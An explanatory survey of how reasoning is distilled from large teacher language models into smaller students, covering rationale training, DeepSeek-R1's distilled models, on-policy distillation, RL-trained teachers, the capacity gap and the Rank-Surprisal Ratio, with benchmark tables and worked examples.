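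Ho and colleagues found that training a student model on several different rationales for each question can improve its accuracy considerably. On multi-step arithmetic problems, their student with 6.7 billion parameters scored 15.0% after training on answers alone, 33.3% with one rationale per question and 53.3% with up to 64. But on commonsense questions, the student trained on answers scored 76.2% and the one trained on rationales scored 56.8%. Writing out a rationale before every answer can evidently make a small model less accurate.

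### Learning the rationale as a separate task

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, the classic example of the rationale method, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) found a way to train a student on rationales without making it write one before it answers. The teacher was again PaLM, which saw about ten worked examples, then wrote a rationale and an answer for each training question. The students were T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters.

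The student learns two tasks, and a short prefix in front of the question indicates which one it should do. With the prefix for "label", the correct output for Roger's problem is just the answer. With the prefix for "rationale", it is the explanation that 2 cans of 3 balls are 6 balls. The loss has a part for each task:

> L = L(label) + λ · L(rationale)

Both parts are token losses like the one above, and λ sets the weight of the rationale loss. The student learns to answer without writing a rationale first, so its users only need the "label" prefix, and each answer takes no more computation than one from a student that never saw a rationale. Hsieh and colleagues rejected the simpler idea of including the rationale in the student's input, because the large teacher would then have to write one for every new question.

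The design also rules out extra text as the source of any gain, because students trained with and without rationales write equally little before they answer. Any difference must come from how training changed their weights.

These are the results for the smallest student, with the full training sets:

| Training of the 220M student | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
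| Rationale and answer as one text | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Rationale and answer as two tasks | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

The gain was large only on ANLI. The task in ANLI, as in e-SNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but its questions are harder. SVAMP has only 200 test questions, all arithmetic word problems, so a difference of 3 points is about six questions. Training on the rationale and answer as one text, as Ho and Magister and their colleagues did, produced almost no gain at this size.

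The reduction in training data was clearer. The training sets ranged from 720 questions for SVAMP to 549,367 for e-SNLI. A student trained with rationales on an eighth of the e-SNLI questions beat one trained on all of them with answers alone. The same result took a quarter of the questions for ANLI, three quarters for CommonsenseQA and four fifths for SVAMP.

The comparison with PaLM attracted attention. The 220-million-parameter student (about 2,000 times smaller than PaLM) beat it on e-SNLI, the 770-million one (about 700 times smaller) on ANLI and SVAMP, and the 11-billion one (about 50 times smaller) on CommonsenseQA. The comparison was uneven because each student had trained for a single test, while PaLM had only a handful of examples in its prompt. Hsieh and colleagues partly answer this objection by training a small model to answer when given PaLM's rationale as input. Their students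 beat this combination too. The results suggest that a company with one narrow task can replace a very large model with a small one, but they don't show that the small model reasons better.

In a second version, the researchers assumed that no correct answers were available and trained the students on PaLM's answers instead. This meant they could not filter out PaLM's mistakes, so the students learned from those too. The 11-billion-parameter student still beat PaLM on three of the four tests. On the fourth, SVAMP, it needed extra questions from another dataset to match PaLM.

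In *TeacherLM*, He, Lai and colleagues (2023) trained a teacher model to write rationales that include background knowledge and common mistakes as well as the steps to an answer. Which addition helped most depended on the dataset.

### From rationales to long reasoning traces

The rationales in these experiments are a few sentences long. Reasoning models write traces thousands of tokens long, in which they try an approach, check it, find an error and start again. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that much smaller models can learn to reason this way from a large model's traces.

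The teacher, R1, learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. On mathematics and programming problems, DeepSeek rewarded it for correct final answers without specifying how to reach them. To make training data for the students, DeepSeek used the familiar procedure on a larger scale. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and the company kept only the correct ones. Where a simple rule couldn't check an answer, another model compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also removed solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 examples of reasoning, and the company added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. The mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens, compared with a few dozen in the example about Roger's tennis balls.

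The students were six Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained them only by fine-tuning on this data for two or three passes, although it expected reinforcement learning to improve them further. On the 2024 AIME competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%, the 7-billion one 55.5% and the 32-billion one 72.6%. R1 scored 79.8%. GPT-4o, a leading model of the time that did not write long traces, scored 9.3%.

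The smallest student was good only at mathematics, because checking its work can't make up for facts that a small model never stored. It scored 33.8% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o, and 16.9% on programming problems, compared with GPT-4o's 32.9%.

DeepSeek also asked whether the small models needed a teacher at all. It took the same 32-billion-parameter base model and trained it directly with reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps:

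| Training of the 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The model that learned from the teacher scored higher on every test than the one trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning with still smaller models failed, as the models' answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics worked, but the model scored only 22.3% on AIME, far below the distilled student of the same size.

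The comparison leaves out the resources used to train the teacher. The distilled student benefits from all the reinforcement learning that went into R1, a model about twenty times its size. *DeepSeek-R1* therefore recommends distillation as the efficient way to make a good small model, but adds that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

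Students now usually have considerable reasoning ability already, and fine-tuning them on a teacher's text can make them worse, as Kajitsuka and colleagues found. Developers also increasingly train students on text that the students write themselves.

### Scoring the student's own text

A student that has only continued its teacher's text is poorly prepared for its own mistakes. Suppose that, on Roger's problem, it writes "2 cans of 3 balls are 5 balls". This sentence never came up in training, so the student has had no practice continuing from it. It will probably build on the error and conclude that 5 + 5 = 10. Filtering makes this worse because it removes most texts that contain mistakes. Long traces include some mistakes and corrections, but the mistakes are the teacher's, and a 6,000-token text gives the student many chances to make its own. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*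 (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes how an early error can cascade through the rest of the text in this way.

Their remedy is to let the student write and the teacher score. In machine learning, a model's way of choosing its next step is its policy, and training is "on-policy" when it uses the model's own output. On-policy distillation works as follows:

1. The student answers a training question as well as it currently can.
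2. The teacher processes the question and the student's answer. At each position it computes how probable it considers every possible next token, but it doesn't write anything.
3. A program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference. The student then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

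The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence. If S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v, one version is:

> KL(S‖T) = Σᵥ S(v) · log(S(v) / T(v))

The loss is the average of this divergence over all positions in the student's text. Suppose that after "2 cans of 3 balls are", the student gives "5" a probability of 0.6 and "6" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.02 and 0.98. The divergence at that position is 1.68. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence falls to 0.08.

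Scoring continues after the mistake. Once the student has written "5", the teacher's probabilities for the following tokens depend on that "5". A teacher that often corrects itself may now favour a word such as "wait", and the student learns to favour it too. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as learning to recover. The idea comes from imitation learning, a method for training robots, where there are theoretical limits on how far errors can build up. The textbook cautions that these limits may not carry over exactly to language models, and that the method is supported largely by its practical success.

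Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the method with the two older ones by asking where the text comes from and how much feedback the student gets:

| Method | Author of the training text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on explanations | Teacher | On every token |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Usually one score for the whole answer |
| On-policy distillation | Student | On every token |

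On Roger's problem, reinforcement learning would give the student a low score for answering 10, without showing where it went wrong. On-policy distillation puts the largest penalty on the "5".

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on T5 students with 77 to 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. On average, the students improved 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems as they did with older forms of distillation, 2.1 times on summaries and 1.7 times on translation. These students had already had ordinary fine-tuning. Scores on gibberish are of little use, so the method needs a student that can write passable answers.

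### Teaching without an explanation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the explanation and the teacher only grades it. On Roger's problem, the student gets the signal that "6" was much more likely than "5" at a certain point, according to the teacher. The signal doesn't include the reason, which is that 2 cans of 3 balls mean 2 × 3. The student has to learn that rule from many such corrections or, if it has already learned the rule, learn to apply it more reliably.

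In this respect the method is closer to what Hinton and colleagues did with images than to a lesson. The probabilities are detailed, but a person can't read them to learn how to solve the problem or to check whether the teacher's reasons are good. The teacher's way of solving the problem also has less influence, because the teacher only responds to the student's attempt. If the student starts with a hopeless approach, the teacher can only score the next token of that attempt.

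Recent experiments suggest that this limitation is real. In *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) call on-policy distillation the dominant way to transfer reasoning to smaller models. They first improved a teacher, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which raised its score on 120 competition problems from 15% to 41%. Standard on-policy distillation from the improved teacher then raised a 0.6-billion-parameter student from 1.0% to 8.9% and a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 6.1% to 19.6%. These gains are large for such small models, but the smaller student gained only about a third as many percentage points as the teacher had, and the larger student about half.

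To find out why, the researchers had the teacher and the students attempt each of 7,496 training problems eight times. The teacher solved 23% of all the problems at least once while the smaller student never did. For the larger student, the figure was 7%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the students see too little of a correct solution to these problems because they never write one.

The form of the KL divergence matters here as well. The version above, known as reverse KL, weights each token by the student's probability, so a token that the student almost never picks has little effect. Forward KL swaps the two models and weights each token by the teacher's probability:

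> KL(T‖S) = Σᵥ T(v) · log(T(v) / S(v))

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. According to the gradients that Chen and colleagues derive, forward KL pushes the student's score for this token up about 100 times as hard as reverse KL does. But forward KL also makes the student spread its probability over everything the teacher might produce, and Agarwal and colleagues note that a small student may then generate text the teacher would almost never produce.

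Chen and colleagues therefore used forward KL on problems the student had never solved and reverse KL on problems it sometimes solved, but less often than the teacher. They skipped problems where the teacher had no advantage, and trained only on the tokens where a correction seemed most useful. With the improved teacher, this method had the best average accuracy of the methods they compared, but it was not consistently the best at producing at least one correct answer in several attempts.

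Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, found that students trained with on-policy distillation improved quickly, then levelled off and sometimes got worse, especially when the teacher came from another model family. With reinforcement learning, students improved more slowly but kept improving. Simply adding the two losses together didn't stop performance from declining later in training.

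Their solution keeps the reward for correct answers and uses the teacher only to distribute it. If one of the student's answers scores above the average of its attempts at that question, more of the credit goes to tokens that the teacher rates as more probable than the student did. If the answer scores below average, the method ignores the teacher's ratings and every token shares the penalty. This method raised Qwen3-4B's average score on a set of mathematics tests from 46.3% to 59.0%, which is 3 points more than with on-policy distillation alone. The result suggests that most of the student's gain comes from matching the teacher, and that checking the final answer adds something the teacher's probabilities lack.

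### Who gets to see the traces

Fine-tuning on explanations requires only text from the teacher, so a developer that shows users its model's complete traces is also publishing training data for its competitors. According to DeepSeek's figures, creating the 800,000 training examples took about 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at rental prices, while training R1 and its experimental predecessor cost about $284,000, not counting the base model they started from.

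Researchers already have to account for reasoning traces spreading from one model to another. For one of its reinforcement learning experiments, DeepSeek wanted a base model that could not have learned from any reasoning model's traces. It chose one from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model.

OpenAI showed o1's users a summary instead of the raw trace, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A summary may be enough for a user who wants to understand an answer, but it leaves out most of the checking and false starts that DeepSeek's students learned to reproduce. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and all six students, so anyone with the necessary hardware can produce full traces.

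On-policy distillation requires even closer access to the teacher, because the teacher has to assign probabilities to text the student has just written, and commercial developers often withhold those probabilities. The teachers in the on-policy experiments above were all models with public weights, or versions the researchers had trained from them.

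## Can a teacher be trained to explain better?

Developers can train a teacher to write more useful explanations by rewarding it based on how a student responds to them. So far, most gains have been a few percentage points.

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for solving problems rather than for explaining the solutions. DeepSeek trained R1 this way, but later used its traces to train six student models. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) argue that solving and teaching are different skills, and one of their comparisons supports this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems, fine-tuned a fresh copy of it on the resulting traces, and then trained the copy with reinforcement learning. It averaged 38.6% on three tests of mathematics and science, while a copy trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 40.8%.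 When GPT-4.1-mini tidied up the traces first, the fine-tuned copy's average rose to 43.9%. The raw traces apparently contained something useful in a form the student couldn't learn from, although GPT-4.1-mini may also have added something of its own.

### Adjusting explanations to the student's results

*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) had earlier presented a way to improve explanations automatically. Its explanations are weights, rather than text, that mark how much each word of a film review, or each patch of an image, mattered to the teacher's decision. As in the test by Pruthi and colleagues, the student trains with explanations and must then predict the teacher's answers without them.

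The method nests one optimisation inside another:

1. The student takes a training step. It learns to give the teacher's answers and to put weight on the same words as the explanation.
2. A program tests the student on other examples, without explanations, and measures how far its answers are from the teacher's.
3. The program calculates how a small change to the explanations in step 1 would have changed the error in step 2. It then adjusts the explanations to reduce that error.

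Ideally, the student would finish training before each adjustment to the explanations, but this would take far too much computation, so the researchers adjust them after every training step. The adjustments never change the teacher's answers. They only change which of the teacher's attention heads, the parts of the network that weight the input in different ways, are used for the explanation.

On film reviews, students trained on 500 examples matched the teacher's verdict 81.7% of the time without explanations, 84.8% with the best of five standard kinds of explanation, and 91.5% with the learned ones. With 2,000 examples, the lead over the best standard kind shrank to just over 1 point. The lead was also small on images, and on judging translations, one standard kind did slightly better with the most training data. All of these gains are in how well students predict the teacher's answers,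 not in how well they do the task itself. A practical advantage of the method is that nobody has to guess which standard kind to use, since the best one varied between tasks.

The researchers also asked three volunteers to rank four kinds of image explanation by how closely each matched the way they would explain a similar decision. The learned explanations ranked first. The volunteers were graduates or graduate students whom the researchers knew, but they didn't know which method had produced which explanation. They only had to judge the explanations, not learn from them.

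### Explaining a solution the teacher already has

Cetin and colleagues apply the same principle to written explanations. Their "Reinforcement-Learned Teacher" is given both the question and the correct solution, and writes the steps between them. A small model can therefore explain problems it could not solve. It also gets a graded reward for every attempt, whereas a model rewarded only for correct answers learns nothing from a problem until it first solves that problem.

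Letting a model see the answer while it writes an explanation is an older idea. Magister and colleagues gave PaLM the correct answers, and *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a similar method from 2022 called STaR. When a model fails a question in STaR, it gets the answer as a hint and writes a rationale for it. The new part is training the teacher to write these explanations well.

To score an explanation, a program places it between the question and the solution and has a student model process the whole text. The student doesn't write anything. The program only reads off the student's probabilities and computes:

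> reward = solution score − λ · surprise
>
> solution score = average of log S(token | question, explanation), over the tokens of the solution
>
> surprise = average of KL(T‖S), over the tokens of the explanation

The solution score is high if the student gives the correct solution a high probability after reading the explanation. The surprise is high if the explanation contains steps that the student gives a low probability. The program measures surprise by comparing the student's probabilities, which are based only on the question and the explanation so far, with the teacher's, which are also based on the solution. The researchers set λ to 3.

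The problem about Roger's tennis balls shows why both parts are necessary. Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so the solution is 11. Suppose the student gives "11" a probability of 0.99 after an explanation that states the answer and 0.95 after one that works it out. If only the solution score counted, the teacher would do best by stating the answer.

But a student given only the question might assign "11" a probability of 0.05 after the words "The answer is". If the teacher assigns "11" a probability of 1, the divergence at this token is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, and the average over the four tokens is 0.75. Suppose that in the longer explanation the student assigns "6" a probability of 0.8, "11" a probability of 0.95, and every other token a probability of 1. The average over that explanation's 16 tokens is then only 0.017.

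| Explanation (invented figures) | Solution score | Surprise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 11" | −0.01 | 0.75 | −2.26 |
| "2 cans of 3 balls are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11." | −0.05 | 0.017 | −0.10 |

Cetin and colleagues confirmed this by training a teacher without the surprise penalty. It learned to repeat the solution, and its students averaged 34.1%, down from 39.2% before they had any of this training.

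An explanation can also score well on average despite one baffling step, if it has many easy tokens. The full reward therefore gives a little extra weight to the most surprising token of the explanation and the least likely token of the solution. Without this extra weight, the teacher wrote explanations nearly twice as long as R1's traces, with many repetitions, and its students averaged 47.4% instead of 49.5%.

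*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives a similar reward from a general statistical method and calls the version by Cetin and colleagues "intuitively designed". The derivation supports the form of the reward but doesn't test how well it works.

### How much the students gained

The teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the training set contained just under 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. Cetin and colleagues fine-tuned students with 7 and 32 billion parameters on its explanations. For comparison, other students trained on traces for the same problems by R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The company Bespoke Labs had already cleaned up those traces. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond:

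| Student | Before training | 1,000 of R1's traces | 1,000 explanations by the small teacher | 17,000 of R1's traces | 17,000 explanations by the small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32B | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

With the full data, the small teacher's advantage is 2 to 3 points, part of which could be chance. The researchers gave each student one attempt at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The small teacher's 7B student solved seven, one more than R1's, and its 32B student solved 20, also one more than R1's. The advantage is clearer with 1,000 examples, at 5 to 6 points. On programming problems, the small teacher's 7B student did slightly worse than R1's (34.6% compared with 36.1%), and the 32B students scored the same.

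Sakana AI, the Japanese company where the three researchers work, gives the results for the 7B student as 26.3% with the small teacher and 18.9% with R1, which are relative improvements over the student's original score (10.3 and 7.4 percentage points). The company says training the 32B student took less than a day on one machine with eight processors, while ordinary reinforcement learning would have taken months.

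The small teacher still depended on R1. The researchers first fine-tuned it on some of R1's traces to teach it the format, and the student that scored its explanations had also trained on those traces. In a separate experiment, they had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem before its reinforcement learning, and ranked them by the reward. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations did better (the correlation was above 0.89), which is good evidence that the reward measures something useful. Even without reinforcement learning, the top-ranked explanations gave about 90% of the benefit of R1's traces, so much of the result comes from the initial fine-tuning and from choosing among several attempts. Reinforcement learning adds perhaps 3 or 4 points. The experiments show that a small model can turn known solutions into good lessons, but not that it could have learned to do so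 without a larger model.

Cetin and colleagues also tried the teacher on the countdown game, in which the player combines three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The teacher had no training on this game, but it wrote explanations for 16,000 solved examples. Students trained on these explanations did better than a model trained on the game directly with reinforcement learning, which scored 50.8%. The skill of explaining seems to carry over somewhat to new material. The comparison favours the students, though, because their teacher received a correct solution to every example, while the other model had to find its own.

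The method's main practical limit is that it needs known solutions. It suits textbook problems and puzzles that a program can generate along with their answers. For a problem that nobody has solved, the developers would first need a model that could solve it. Cetin and colleagues also tested only teachers with 7 billion parameters.

### What a teacher that knows the answer leaves out

A teacher that can see the solution has no reason to hesitate, but a student facing a new problem often does. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent test of this concern in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. They used the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces as both teacher and student.

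On 100 difficult problems, the model wrote 13,054 tokens on average when it worked alone, including about 180 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". When it could see a complete earlier solution, with the reasoning trace, it wrote 1,873 tokens and about nine such words. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 texts of each kind, all with correct answers:

| Training of the 7B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
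|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Texts written without the solution | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Texts written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the student learned to sound confident without the information that justified the confidence, and so lost the habit of catching its own errors. The texts also differed greatly in length, so part of the damage may have come from the student having less room to compute.

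The result doesn't refute the work of Cetin and colleagues, who trained their teacher specifically to suit a student. Its explanations were on average 39% longer than R1's traces and often included extra checks. The surprise penalty may have contributed to this, since a student trained on R1's traces assigns high probability to words such as "wait". How much the teacher sees also matters. When Kim and colleagues showed the model only the final write-up of a solution, without the trace, it wrote almost as much as when it worked alone and hesitated nearly as often.

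Writing an explanation backwards from an answer can go wrong. *TraceForge* (2026) compares two sets of training data that had the same answers from a strong model and differed only in the source of their reasoning traces. Students trained on one set scored about 60% on two programming tests, while students trained on the other scored 4% and 7%. The traces in the low-scoring set often restated the answer instead of deriving it. Scores that low suggest that training damaged the students rather than just teaching them less.

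*Rebellious Student* (2026) went further and reversed the signal from a teacher that had seen a successful solution. Its training encourages the student to depart from what that teacher would write, and this improved results across several families of models. The experiments covered only mathematics, and the teacher and student were the same model, but the results suggest that imitating a teacher that has seen the answer isn't always the best way to learn to find it.

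### Moving the teacher closer to the student

In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a teacher that has to solve each problem itself. They want to make the teacher's reasoning more like the student's to reduce the capacity gap, where a student may learn less from a teacher far stronger than itself.

Simply training the teacher to copy the student's probabilities works only briefly. On questions about dates, the teacher's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.8% as it picked up the student's errors. Its students' scores peaked at 38.5% and then dropped to 29.0%. Lei and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning with a reward that has three parts:

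- **Closeness to the student:** The teacher loses reward where its probabilities differ from the student's. Early in training, only the 30% of tokens with the largest differences count, so that stock phrases such as "The answer is" don't drown out the difficult steps. The share gradually grows to 100%.
- **Length:** Each step costs something for every token, but less if the teacher and the student are both unsure how the step begins. This is meant to remove padding while keeping the steps where a decision takes place.
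- **Correctness:** The teacher earns a reward if its final answer is right.

This reward favors reasoning that is correct, short and close to the student's own, on the assumption that such reasoning is easier to learn from. Unlike the reward of Cetin and colleagues, it does not measure whether an explanation makes the correct solution more likely for the student.

The researchers tested two teacher-student pairs on four sets of questions, using three distillation methods. The Qwen teacher had 3 billion parameters and its student had 0.5 billion, while the Gemma pair was smaller still. In their results table, the trained teacher raised the students' scores by an average of 4.9 points for Qwen and 3.0 for Gemma, but the paper's text gives larger figures, 7.4 and 3.6.

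Only one of the three methods trains the student on text the teacher wrote. That method raised the Qwen student's average from 37.4% to 41.1% and the Gemma student's from 23.0% to 25.6%. The largest gain, 6.3 points, came from a method in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the text and the teacher supplied only its probabilities, so that gain can't be due to better-written explanations. On competition mathematics, the gains were between 0.1 and 2.5 points. The models are very small by current standards, so it is unclear whether the approach would help a more capable student.

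### Preparing for the student's mistakes

In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores, so the teacher also needs to be able to work from a student's unfinished answer. A teacher that easily solves a problem on its own may go wrong when it has to continue from a student's muddled start. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* that a teacher's accuracy can drop substantially even when the student has written only a little.

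Researchers trained a teacher model with 4 billion parameters to continue reasoning that a student model had left unfinished. The teacher could not delete or rewrite the student's text, and it earned a reward if its continuation reached the correct answer. Later, during the student's training, the teacher briefly took over at points where it was likely to reconsider a step and the student was not. It also scored every token of the resulting text, including the ones it had written.

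A student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 22.5% on eight mathematics tests before training, 39.4% after standard on-policy distillation and 47.7% with the new method. Most of the improvement over the standard method came from letting the teacher take over. An existing method that also lets the teacher take over, but uses an ordinarily trained teacher, reached 45.4%, so the teacher's special training added about 2 points. The advantage held in three training runs. The same teacher also helped a smaller student whose mistakes it had never practised on.

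Cetin, Lei, Ma and their colleagues all finish training the teacher before the student's final training begins, so the teacher's training can't adjust to what the student learns later. Cetin and colleagues leave open whether training both together would work better. *AutoScaffold* (2026) describes a step in that direction, in which the teacher revises its hints during the student's reinforcement learning. Early hints describe broad procedures, and later ones address particular errors. Once the student succeeds often and gains little from a hint, the teacher keeps the text but shows it less frequently.

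## Why does a stronger teacher not always produce a better student?

A stronger teacher answers more questions correctly, but how much a student learns also depends on whether the teacher's text suits that student. A student may even learn less from a far stronger teacher than from a weaker one. This effect, called the capacity gap, occurs in very small students but is less consistent than early results suggested. Lei and colleagues tried to reduce it.

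### Where the finding comes from

Researchers first reported the gap for the classic form of distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for it in training on reasoning traces. They used 7,500 competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and ten students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions.

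They made two comparisons. One was between a large and a small teacher, the Qwen2.5 models with 72 and 3 billion parameters. The other was between two teachers of the same size that write differently. QwQ-32B-Preview writes long reasoning traces, while Qwen2.5-32B writes short solutions. These are the average scores of eight of the students on five mathematics tests:

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
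|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2% | 54.3% | 57.6% | 53.3% |

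All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and all five larger ones did better with long traces. The teacher's size mattered less. Only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, although the paper describes the gap as affecting models of up to 3 billion parameters in general.

Some of these differences depend on very few questions. Two of the 30 AIME problems account for more than 40% of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's 3.1-point loss with long traces. But the same student scored 4.8 points lower on the MATH test, which has thousands of problems, so chance can't explain the whole loss.

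One worked example suggests what goes wrong. After training on long traces, the 3-billion-parameter student kept repeating its thoughts and failed to stop, while after training on short ones it gave a wrong answer. Its responses averaged 3,385 tokens with long-trace training and 576 with short-trace training. Size isn't the only factor, because the gap was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics than for the general model of the same size. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students often lack the background knowledge that a strong teacher's reasoning assumes.

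### Eleven teachers and five students

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, ran a much larger comparison with newer models. Each of 11 reasoning models wrote a trace for each of the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers fine-tuned five base models on each teacher's traces. They repeated the whole procedure three times and averaged the results. The table gives part of their grid, with scores averaged over four mathematics tests:

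| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1% | 77.1% | 28.1% | 55.8% | 29.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 66.7% | 15.2% | 47.9% | 22.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 77.4% | 27.1% | 61.2% | 33.0% |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0% | 68.8% | 22.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7% | 54.1% | 14.5% | 40.2% | 18.2% |
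| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5% | 74.6% | 26.5% | 61.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 76.8% | 28.2% | 61.9% | 33.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter student scored 29.6% after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 34.2% after training on traces from Qwen-3-8B, a model about 80 times smaller than R1 and almost 9 points weaker. The 14-billion-parameter student did better with R1's traces, scoring 77.1% compared with 74.6% with Qwen-3-8B's. So far, these results are consistent with the capacity gap.

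Other results in the grid don't fit this pattern. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored about as low as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student, yet R1 was its second-best teacher. GPT-OSS-120B was a poor teacher for every student, including the strongest. Qwen-3-4B-Thinking came within a point of the best result for all five students, so the figures hardly support Yang and colleagues' use of it as an example of a weaker teacher that can be ineffective for a strong student.

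Across the grid, a teacher's own score was a poor predictor of how well its students did. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.23, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. For the teacher's number of parameters, the correlation was 0.01.

### Improbable text that the student nearly chose

Yang and colleagues argue that a trace can be unsuitable because it is either too familiar to the student or too foreign. If the student would have written almost the same text itself, it learns little, because fine-tuning raises the score of the teacher's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student already gives that token. When p is 0.99, almost nothing changes. If the text is completely foreign, the student has no existing pattern to strengthen. The most useful text should lie in between.

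Probability alone can't locate that middle ground. A token with a probability of 0.005 may be the student's third choice, if the student is nearly certain of its first, or its hundredth, if it is very unsure. Yang and colleagues therefore use two measures for each token:

> surprisal: s = −log p
>
> rank: r = 1 + the number of tokens the student considers more probable

The ratio r/s is low for a token that is improbable but still near the top of the student's ranked list of possible next tokens. In a simulation with an artificial student, text that followed one of the student's less common patterns had an average probability of 0.10 and an average rank of 4.3. Text that followed none of its patterns had almost the same average probability, 0.08, but an average rank of 11.6.

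Averaging r/s over a real trace doesn't work, because many tokens are almost certain. A surprisal close to zero makes the ratio enormous, and the averages in the experiment ran into the tens of millions. The solution is to weight each token's ratio by its surprisal, so that the nearly certain tokens count for little. The surprisals then cancel:

> Σ s · (r/s) / Σ s = Σ r / Σ s

A few tokens with ranks in the thousands could still dominate the sum, so the researchers count every rank above 100 as 100. This gives the Rank-Surprisal Ratio:

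> RSR = Σ min(r, 100) / Σ s

Suppose the student is working on Roger's tennis balls and has just read "2 cans of 3 balls are 6 balls." The teacher's trace might continue in one of these ways:

| Next three tokens (invented figures) | Probabilities | Ranks | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So the total" | 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.38 | 7.9 |
| "Let me check" | 0.03, 0.70, 0.20 | 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 5.47 | 1.1 |
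| "Ergo summate both" | 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.01 | 150, 400, 12 | 212 | 23.03 | 9.2 |

The student would probably have written "So the total" anyway. "Ergo summate both" is unlike anything it tends to write. "Let me check" has the lowest ratio because the student would rarely begin that way, but each word is among its top choices at that point. Complete traces in the experiment had ratios of around 3, because most tokens in any trace are predictable and add 1 to the total rank but almost nothing to the total surprisal.

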